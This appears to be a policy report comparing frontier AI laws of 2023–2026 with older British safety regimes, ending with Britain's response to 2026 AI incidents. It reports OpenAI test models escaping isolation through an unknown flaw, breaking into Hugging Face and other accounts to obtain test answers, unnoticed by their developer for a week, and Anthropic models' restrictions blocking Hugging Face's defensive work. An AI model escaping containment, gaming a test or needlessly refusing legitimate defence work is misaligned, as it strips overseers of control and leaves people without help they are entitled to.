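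In most of the regimes that came without a disaster, the people who wanted to carry on the activity needed the law. Embryo researchers feared a ban, and private train companies could not start work until someone decided who was fit to run trains. If nuclear licensing counts as one of these regimes, it fits the pattern too, because the electricity boards needed rules on liability for their reactors. Genetic manipulation fits less well. A moratorium made biologists want rules in 1974, but by the 1990s their laboratories were working normally and the consent requirement came from Europe.

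Oil companies, drug makers and builders of tower blocks were already in business and could continue under the old law. In all three industries, approval became a requirement only after many people had died. The sample is small, and the pattern might not hold in a different set of countries, but it suggests that a disaster matters most when an established industry can operate without the new law.

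## Frontier AI laws made or promised without a disaster, 2023 to 2026

Frontier AI developers, like the oil companies and drug makers before them, are already in business and can keep operating under existing law. Between 2023 and 2026, several governments tried to regulate them anyway, before any AI catastrophe had occurred. The European Union and three American states passed laws. Britain, which has decades of experience with safety cases, promised a law but had not introduced one by May 2026.

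### Britain's promise of binding rules

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set out the British position in a speech in October 2023. He said that only the developers were testing the safety of their models, and he did not want the country to rely on companies to assess themselves. But he refused to rush into regulation, because he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Instead he announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a public body to build that understanding, and launched it a week later at an international summit at Bletchley Park.

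At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. That agreement had no legal force, so AISI could test only what a developer chose to give it. The 1982 rules for chemical works only required operators to notify HSE, but they were legally binding.

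Sunak's government accepted in February 2024 that every country would eventually need legislation on AI, but only once the risks were better understood. Labour's manifesto that summer went further, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). A month later, after Labour had won the election, the King's Speech said only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation".

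Neither text mentioned licences or safety cases. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said a bill the following year would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn AISI into an independent body. He thought the agreements were working and wanted the law to make them last. Developers would have had to submit their models for testing, but they could still have released a model that failed unless the bill also let AISI stop a release.

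The bill did not come in 2025. Ministers gave several reasons:

- In January Keir Starmer, the prime minister, launched a plan to expand the use of AI and said that Britain would test and understand the technology before regulating it. This was close to Sunak's argument.
- In February newspapers reported that ministers were holding the bill back to stay in step with the new Trump administration, which disliked AI regulation. That month the government also renamed AISI the AI Security Institute, to emphasise crime and national security.
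- By June Kyle wanted a more comprehensive bill that would also deal with copyright, which meant waiting for the next session of Parliament.
- Throughout the year, ministers answered questions from MPs by saying that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point where people use them.

Starmer's argument for testing first had some merit, because American drug approval had also depended on better tests, and AISI was doing similar groundwork for AI. But the argument grew weaker as AISI tested more models, and it never applied to simple duties such as reporting incidents. The copyright plan probably hurt the bill's chances more than this argument did. It tied a narrow measure aimed at a few companies to a bitter dispute between AI developers and Britain's musicians, writers and publishers.

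The next session of Parliament opened on 13 May 2026. *The King's Speech 2026* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists 37 bills and draft bills, none of them on AI. Neither the speech nor Starmer's introduction to it mentioned AI. Starmer wrote that the immediate challenge was "to keep removing barriers to growth". One bill was to reduce unnecessary regulation, and another was to speed up the removal of unsafe cladding, nearly nine years after the Grenfell Tower fire.

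Ministers did have one relevant power, under the Crime and Policing Act 2026. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), says the Act lets them make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content. They had not used the power by October. A general power like this can matter a great deal, since ministers used the Health and Safety at Work Act to regulate genetic manipulation and chemical works without going back to Parliament. But a power designed mainly for illegal content may not cover the approval of new models.

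### Licences and safety cases for AI models

The government had proposals to choose from. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI was openly calling for the licensing of powerful models in 2023. That July, Markus Anderljung and co-authors, including staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published *Frontier AI Regulation*.

Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons for acting before a model's release. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and testers may miss them. Once the public can use a model, its developer may be unable to prevent misuse. Copies can also spread through open publication or theft, and unlike an unsafe oil platform, a model that thousands of people have downloaded may be impossible to shut down.

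"Frontier AI Regulation", a 2023 paper, proposed that experts write safety standards, that developers register with and report to government, and that a regulator enforce the standards. A developer would assess a model's risks, let outsiders examine it, use the results to decide whether to release it, and monitor it afterwards. Licensing was the strongest form of enforcement considered, and the paper supported it only for the riskiest activities, where weaker rules looked inadequate. The paper also warned that large companies might capture the regulator. Critics of licensing added that it could shut out small firms and people who publish their models openly.

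Buhl and colleagues' proposal for safety cases, a year later, left more to the developer. They thought companies could begin by writing safety cases for their own decisions, and that governments could require them later. Researchers at AISI and elsewhere soon published a template for one kind, which argues that a model is too weak to be dangerous. For cyberattacks, the argument runs roughly like this:

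1. The developer lists the ways in which a model could help someone do serious damage, such as finding flaws in a power company's software.
2. It chooses test tasks that stand in for each of these, and that should be easier than the real attack.
3. It gives the model good tools and skilled prompting, so that a failure reflects the model's limits and not a lazy test.
4. If the model still fails, the developer concludes that it could not do the harder, real thing.

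Each step can go wrong, particularly the third, since a model may be capable of more than its testers find. More seriously, the whole argument no longer holds when models improve. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose cyber capabilities *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls unprecedented. The developer of such a model has to argue that its safeguards will hold against determined attackers, which is much harder to demonstrate.

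In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell doubted that drug-style approval would work for frontier AI if governments simply copied it. They found four main problems, the first of which is defining the product. A pill is the same in the trial and in the pharmacy, but developers and customers keep altering a model and connecting it to new tools. Second, regulators know roughly what kinds of harm a drug can do, but nobody can list all the harms AI could do, let alone give each a probability. Third, a bad drug mostly injures the people who take it, while harm from AI can spread to people who never used it. Finally, responsibility is divided among those who train a model, adapt it, sell it and use it, so it is unclear who should apply for approval. Carpenter and Ezell thought that better testing and experience with weaker rules could make approval more workable.

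A safety case regime deals with some of these problems better than drug approval does. Offshore operators already revise their safety cases after material changes, so a changing product is a familiar problem. So is divided responsibility, though the railway's cascade of safety cases handled it badly. Uncertainty about the harms is the hardest of the four problems. HSE could check an operator's figures against decades of records on valves and hoses, but developers have no such records on how often a model deceives its testers.

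### The European AI Act

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, mainly to regulate particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants. ChatGPT appeared while the Parliament and the member states were still amending the text, and they added duties for general-purpose models. Late in 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for leaving such models to codes of conduct, partly to protect their own start-ups. The final Act, which came into force in August 2024, made the duties binding, and they have applied since August 2025.

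The strictest duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, assess and reduce the serious risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents.

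A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how developers can meet their duties. Developers that sign it must write a safety framework for the company and a report on each new model. The report must explain why the developer thinks the remaining risks are acceptable, which makes it something like a short safety case. A developer can refuse to sign, as Meta did, but must then show another way that it is meeting its duties.

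The Act goes beyond notification on the scale of legal force and is close to the safety reports that British chemical works have written since 1984. The Commission can question the developer's argument, but the developer need not wait for an answer before releasing the model. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can demand changes or have the model withdrawn from the market. HSE's power to prohibit a dangerous plant works in much the same way, and both powers take effect only when the regulator acts.

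No catastrophe prompted these duties. Lawmakers were already working on a bill when a popular new product made gaps in the bill obvious, and adding a chapter was easier than starting again. Congress did something similar with the drug bill in 1938, but it was responding to deaths.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's first and strictest frontier AI bill was SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. It would have required developers to assess risks, adopt safeguards and have an outside auditor check them. It would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models, but developers would not have needed the board's approval before releasing a model.

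Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models regardless of whether they were used for anything risky. He then asked a group of academics for advice. They recommended transparency, whistleblower protections and incident reporting, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, which largely followed their advice. In Britain, Cullen's and Hackitt's recommendations had similarly shaped the law after disasters.

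SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they deal with catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

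New York softened its RAISE Act in a similar way. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law, and they dropped the ban. From January 2027, large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

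The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will also require large developers to have an independent audit every year, which no other state does.

All three laws require more than the basic facts in a chemical company's notification, because developers must also describe their precautions. But California and New York do not require developers to show an official that those precautions are adequate, so their laws fall between notification and a safety report. Illinois's law is closer to a safety report, because someone outside the company will check its work. An outside check can still be careless, as QinetiQ's was when it signed off the Nimrod safety case.

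Publication gives these laws one advantage over early British safety reports, which went mainly to HSE, because journalists, rival companies and the developer's own staff can compare a published framework with what the developer does. If the developer breaks its framework, the state can seek a fine.

### Executive orders in Washington

In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to order developers training very large models to notify the federal government and share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. For most of the next year his officials dismissed concerns about dangerous models and tried to override state AI laws.

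Bullock dates the change of mood to the announcement of Mythos. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that in late May 2026 the White House postponed signing an order on advanced models after inviting AI executives to the ceremony. That draft would have given the government up to 90 days' access to a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. On 2 June, Trump signed a version allowing 30 days.

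The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires officials to create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". The order also requires officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers can offer the government early access to covered models.

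Under one clause, nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use that section of the order as their authority for a licensing scheme, but the clause does not ban licensing, and Congress can still create such a scheme.

The White House's voluntary framework is difficult to classify. The White House finished it in August but had not published it by mid-September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By October, Conner (2026) was calling it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders could not be sure which models it covered, or whether participating companies could still share their models with other governments. That last question matters to Britain because AISI depends on American developers for the models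 it tests.

On 29 September the White House announced another executive order and a non-binding accord with the industry. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies and the president's AI task force set dates for four of its goals, including the end of the month for hiring outside safety auditors. The companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. If the companies meet these deadlines, they will have auditors at least a year before Illinois requires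 any, but nobody can fine them if they miss them.

### The bills before Congress

Licensing has had supporters in Congress since 2023, when Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed an independent body to license advanced models. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, a Senate bill from the previous Congress, would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce, but neither proposal became law.

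The first serious federal draft of 2026, the Great American AI Act, was much closer to California's law. It appeared as a discussion draft in June. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, it would make developers with more than $500 million in revenue publish safety frameworks, publish reports before releasing new models, and report accidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models. In exchange, it would suspend state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this could displace all three state frontier laws. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so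 many state laws.

OpenAI proposed its own plan, which would require an evaluation by CAISI before each release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of that plan, points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could proceed if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI were understaffed, its evaluations would therefore have almost no effect. The plan resembles the American drug law of 1938, except that the drug law gave officials the power to object.

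Two more bills followed on 23 July. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would provide for federal oversight of frontier AI, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent it to committee. Two other members introduced a bill requiring developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The second bill would impose a safety requirement, like the one for emergency valves on North Sea pipelines, but would not make developers ask permission.

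By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their latest bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A week later, Sanders unveiled a far more drastic bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). By then a series of incidents involving AI agents had alarmed politicians, so these later proposals were not made in complete calm.

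In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three bills that would each let a new Commerce Department regulator block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the loosest of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who led the original bill with Trahan, had not joined the new version.

The SAFE AI Act would go further. Three House members, one of them a Republican, released an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and then a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could stop a release. CAISI could also limit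 how fast a model's capabilities grew. Most of this would not start for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the proposal's biggest weakness.

Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would clearly require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations carrying out the checks. According to a release carried by Targeted News Service, Schiff introduced the bill on 3 December, so Congress had not had time to act on it.

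The table shows the status of each measure in early December 2026. "Blocking power" means that the government could stop a model, but the developer would not necessarily need the government's consent first.

| Measure | Status | Nearest degree of legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, largest models | Duties apply since August 2025 | Safety report |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Between notification and safety report |
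| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Between notification and safety report |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027, audits from 2028 | Close to safety report |
| US executive order of June 2026 | In force | None, because access is voluntary |
| US industry accord | Agreed, not binding | None |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Not law | Blocking power |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Blocking power, close to acceptance |
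| MONITOR Act | Introduced 3 December 2026 | Acceptance or licence |
| British AI bill | Promised in 2024, not introduced | Unknown |

### How well the pattern holds

Legislators in Europe and the United States have required disclosure, incident reports and audits without a disaster to prompt them, but they have not required anyone to get approval before releasing a frontier model. The governors of California and New York rejected even their legislatures' bans on unreasonably dangerous releases.

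China is an exception. Since August 2023, its rules on generative AI have required companies to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many services to the public. In practice, companies wait for official clearance. No AI disaster led to these rules. Their main purpose is to control what chatbots say about politics, so, like Britain's embryo law, they are an approval regime with a motive other than preventing accidents. They still show that a sufficiently determined government can make AI companies seek permission.

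Europe also requires outside approval for some products that contain AI, such as many medical devices, but it took that requirement from existing product law. It has no such requirement for the general-purpose model inside the product.

The American framework is harder to classify. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A developer that believes it cannot release a model over the government's objection is seeking approval, whatever the order says. But no statute requires developers to seek approval, the criteria are secret, and a president can drop the arrangement as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order. British biologists in 1978 also faced tighter control in practice than in law, and a legal duty to get consent followed more than a decade later. The American arrangement could develop in the same way.

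It began with the announcement of Mythos, which had part of the effect of a disaster because it was sudden and convinced officials that serious harm was possible. The announcement does not fit Birkland's definition very well, since anyone with a computer was a possible victim and Anthropic knew before everyone else. Still, a demonstration of what a model could do changed the White House's position more than years of warnings had, much as Berg's letter did for genetic manipulation.

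The missing approval also has explanations other than the lack of a disaster. Methods of testing models are immature, the Trump administration came to office opposed to regulation, and developers have money to spend on lobbying. There has also been little time. Britain took six years to license embryo research after the Warnock report, and Anderljung and colleagues published their proposal only in 2023. By the ten-year limit used for disasters, it would be too early to call the idea a failure before 2033.

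In the older industries, approval without a disaster usually came when the people being regulated needed a law. AI developers can operate without one, but many would like a single federal law in place of a growing number of state laws. Congress can therefore offer them that in exchange for accepting regulation, and the Great American AI Act offered it in exchange for disclosure alone. The three stronger bills from December would require much more of developers while leaving stricter state laws in place, so developers would gain much less from them.

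## The AI incidents of 2026 and Britain's response

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody was hurt, but this was the closest frontier AI had come to the kind of accident that preceded Britain's older safety laws. In early September, British ministers refused to regulate AI developers through a bill already before Parliament. In October they proposed a clause that would do some of this, and in December they opposed compulsory testing because Britain might lose access to foreign models as a result.

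### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out that month, and a more capable prototype. OpenAI had cut them off from the internet for the test. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) describes how the models used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then searched Hugging Face for the answers to the test.

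The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July. Most of the models' approximately 17,600 actions failed, but enough worked to produce what OpenAI called a "platform-level compromise". The models also got into four accounts on other online services. They do not seem to have been trying to break anything. A Hugging Face employee noticed that whenever the models gave the company's cloud systems a destructive command, they ran it only as a simulation.

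Hugging Face's staff first tried to fight the intruder with Anthropic's models, but the models' safety restrictions blocked much of the work. The staff then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. According to a Reuters report that Forlini cites, OpenAI realised only after the announcement that its models were responsible. Its employees began to see signs of the escape over the following weekend, and the company admitted its part on 21 July.

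For about a week after the attack began, OpenAI apparently did not know what its models had done, which is more worrying than the theft of some test answers.

A law requiring approval before release might not have helped, because the incident happened during a test inside the company. OpenAI says it never meant to release the prototype, which it has since deactivated and locked away from its own researchers. A safety case would have missed the temporary pipe at Flixborough for a similar reason. To catch this kind of failure, a regime would have to cover internal work, much as a nuclear site licence covers each stage of building a reactor. The developer would then have had to argue that the test's isolation would hold against models chosen for their skill at breaking into systems.

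### How it compares with Piper Alpha

The incident meets most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden and rare. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes it as the first publicly known case of an AI system designing and carrying out such an attack on its own. The public and most officials learned of the break-in at about the same time, and learned who was behind it five days later. Reuters reported that Hugging Face told the FBI, but not when, so some American officials may have known earlier.

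The harm was small, so the incident counts mainly as a sign of greater harm to come, which Birkland's definition allows. People treated it that way at once. By 22 July, Fortune (2026) had called it a warning shot and asked whether it would finally lead to regulation.

Birkland also expects the harm to fall on a definable place or community, and the 2026 incidents fit that description badly. The victims were one company and a few account holders, but the next victim could be almost anyone who uses a computer. Offshore workers knew in 1988 that another Piper Alpha would kill people like them, and they had unions to speak for them. Nobody has a comparable reason to campaign about escaped AI models.

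The Hugging Face attack differs much more from Piper Alpha itself, a fire that killed 167 people and sent flames 200 metres into the air. The main public evidence of the attack is a 23-page technical report. Blame was easier to assign, though, because OpenAI admitted within two weeks that its models had carried out the attack.

British ministers also had no obvious authority over what had happened. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) describes an American model that attacked an American company, which then turned to a Chinese model for help. Britain had not changed its offshore law even after the Alexander Kielland disaster, and the Hugging Face incident gave ministers even less reason to act.

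OpenAI investigated the incident itself, with outside advisers and oversight from its Safety and Security Committee, and there was no public inquiry like Lord Cullen's. The company promised to publish a technical report, but it could decide what to disclose. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the incident was "unprecedented" and an important moment for AI safety. At a meeting with journalists on 23 July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the incident because the investigation was ongoing.

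### Chatbot deaths and AI-assisted attacks

People have died in cases involving chatbots. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to kill himself. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. Such deaths happen one at a time and in different places, and each family has to prove that the person would not have died without the chatbot. They resemble the slowly rising death tolls that Birkland's definition leaves out. The best-known cases are also in American courts, which can award damages but do not advise British ministers on legislation.

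Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to a transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Some of the increase may have come from victims being quicker to suspect AI and report it, but so steep a rise is hard to explain that way alone.

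One of the attacks hit the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that AI tools were used, though investigators were still at work (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The attack is the best British candidate for a focusing event so far, because it was sudden and struck a public body on which millions of people depend. But if AI was involved, a criminal or a hostile state probably used it as a tool, so people would blame the attacker and the department's defences before they blamed the AI developer.

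| Event | Deaths | Visible to the public | Clear culprit | British jurisdiction | Public inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piper Alpha, 1988 | 167 | Very | Occidental | Yes | Yes, led by a judge |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | None | Hardly | OpenAI | No | No, company review |
| Deaths alleged in chatbot lawsuits | Several | One family at a time | Disputed | Mostly American cases | No, civil courts |
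| Attack on DWP, 2026 | None reported | Somewhat | Not yet known | Yes, over the victim | No, government reviews |

### From July to September 2026

Burnham took office in the week that OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, as Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) note in an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment. Shortly before he took over, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham's team did not see AI as a priority in itself, though they were not ignoring it.

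The government had no AI bill, but its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and IT contractors, and require these organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. According to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), ministers introduced it in November 2025 and the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026. The Lords held their first full debate on it on 14 July, the day after the Hugging Face attack ended and two days before anybody announced the attack. Because the Commons had passed the bill before the attack, any change to the bill in response would have to start in the Lords.

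Peers went through the bill in detail on 1 and 3 September. Some wanted it to cover AI developers, but the government refused. The cyber minister, Baroness Lloyd, argued that regulating developers would not stop hostile people from misusing AI, according to ThreatCluster's *UK Cyber Bill Excludes AI Vendors Amid Rising Concerns*. The government preferred voluntary safeguards, including testing by AISI.

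Lloyd's argument has some force where the threat comes from criminals, who can download a model that no British regulator controls. But it does not address the Hugging Face incident, which involved no hostile user. The models attacked the company while their own developer was testing them, so the obvious remedy to consider was rules for the developer.

On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what the Hugging Face incident meant for Britain's safety arrangements, whether developers had to report such incidents, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. By then peers were also asking for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*).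 A week later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a new AI bill and a single regulator with powers of enforcement (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026), though its main concern was people's rights when organisations use AI to make decisions about them.

The voluntary arrangements then began to look unreliable. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, this came up in the Commons just after Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI would threaten humanity's survival within ten years at more than 10%. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security". Anthropic was free to withhold the model, whereas a chemical company that refused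 to admit an HSE inspector would be committing an offence.

### The October statement and the new clause

By 12 October the government had changed its position. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) said Britain could not rely solely on developers to assess the risks of their own systems. He said ministers were considering how to strengthen the cyber bill against "loss of control", in which AI systems escape human oversight, and how organisations could identify and report near misses. He also announced work on how the government should respond if AI agents cause serious harm.

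The attention to near misses recalls the wiring failures that British Rail could keep to itself before Clapham. Hugging Face chose to publish what had happened to it, but a less open company might have repaired its systems and said nothing. OpenAI might then have taken longer to find out.

Narayan also reported that the government had been working with the developers and with Washington to retain AISI's early access to new models, and that AISI was now testing several, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He presented this as a success, but if the government has to negotiate to keep its access, it plainly has no right to it. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a press release from the same day, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." The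 older British regimes rest on the same principle, but they also give the regulator a say in whether the operator has controlled the risks.

On 19 October the government tabled its amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the official purpose was to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them. The detail would follow in regulations, after ministers had consulted the industry.

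In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argued that the clause would go much further, letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to test their own models and impose sanctions on those that refused. The government would reach developers through their customers, because if an energy company or a data centre used a model, both the model and its developer could come under the bill as a "critical supplier". Smith objected that ministers had introduced such a broad power at the last stage for substantial changes, and expected Parliament to have only one real chance to examine it, on Monday 26 October.

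The two accounts are compatible, because a clause of this kind lets ministers decide how much of the power it gives them to use. Ministers used a similar power in the Health and Safety at Work Act to make both the mild notification rules for chemical sites and the much stricter offshore rules. A minister could use the new clause to require little more than incident reports.

Even on Smith's reading, the clause would not create an approval regime, since a developer could release a model without anyone's approval. The powers it gave would be closer to those HSE has over chemical works. The clause would apply only where an essential service depended on the model. The prototype that helped to attack Hugging Face had no customers, so the clause would presumably not have covered it.

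The Hugging Face incident probably would not have moved the government alone. Ministers had known about it for six weeks when Lloyd turned the peers down, and they tabled their own clause less than seven weeks after that. Between those two decisions, Anthropic reportedly withheld a model, several insiders gave public warnings, and committees in both Houses kept asking questions. The incident was still the example that everybody used, and the language about loss of control and near misses fits it.

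The bill had not become law by the end of November. Burnham was promising to pass it with a further amendment, made in response to the attack on DWP, committing the government to review whether its own services should come under the new rules. Ministers had also dealt with the most obvious gap first after Piper Alpha and Grenfell.

### The committee's ten gaps

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the most complete British proposal. According to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), hearings began on 13 October with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. The committee then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, before questioning AISI and senior officials.

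The committee published its first report on 18 November, five weeks after that hearing. Cullen's Piper Alpha inquiry took far longer, but the MPs had no accident to reconstruct. Although seven of the committee's eleven members belonged to the governing party, the MPs had less influence than Cullen because ministers had not asked for their advice or promised to follow it.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI but points out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that it will hear about an incident, or that anyone will act if it thinks a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees. The committee identified ten gaps in British law, and almost all have a counterpart in an older industry.

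| Gap identified by the committee | Closest counterpart in older British law |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | The "reasonably practicable" test |
| Legal power to get access to models | HSE inspectors' right to enter a workplace |
| Independent checks on safety claims | HSE's assessment of offshore safety cases |
| Controls on training, containment and internal use | Nuclear licence conditions |
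| Safety evidence before release | Safety reports or safety cases |
| Compulsory incident reporting | The duty Hidden wanted for signal failures |
| Power to restrict or halt a model's use | Notices prohibiting dangerous work |
| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Consent to release genetically modified organisms |
| Liability and compensation | The nuclear Act of 1959 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | The 1992 Act protecting offshore safety representatives |

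The comparison with genetically modified organisms is especially close. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), it may be no more able to recall the model than a biologist is to recall a modified organism after releasing it.

The fifth gap is the most important one for the history of safety cases, but the committee's summary describes it ambiguously, as the "absence of safety-proof evidence before release". "Proof" suggests that developers would have to demonstrate that a model is safe, which is the main idea of a safety case. But the summary does not use the term "safety case", and a file of test results is also evidence. Filling the first gap, on acceptable risk, would give a safety case its objective, and filling the third would provide someone to check the claims. A law that filled all three gaps could easily become a safety case regime, but it could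 also end up like California's, which requires only disclosure.

Ministers could fill the seventh gap with a power like the one HSE has over chemical works. They would not have to make companies get their safety cases accepted, as operators of oil platforms must.

The committee thought no single law would be enough, so it also wanted a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for people who misuse models, and an international convention. The general duty would be the most familiar of these, because employers have owed one to their workers and neighbours since 1974. Governments usually take about two months to reply to a select committee, so a reply was not yet due in early December.

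### AISI's letter and the Prime Minister's evidence

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister a few times a year. He read out parts of a letter AISI had sent him the day before. AISI wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up their work. It was "highly uncertain" how far this would go, and whether AI might eventually build better AI with no human involvement. It also believed, with great uncertainty, that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

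Burnham called this a "dangerous tipping point". He had spoken two days earlier to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and he told the MPs that some people in the laboratories were worried and thought governments should intervene. The AI companies continued their work while warning Burnham about it, unlike Berg and his fellow biologists, who had stopped the experiments they warned about.

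He proposed four principles. People must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers must be open about the risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, must be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should be used for good purposes and kept from people who would misuse it. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, said these echoed the committee's report.

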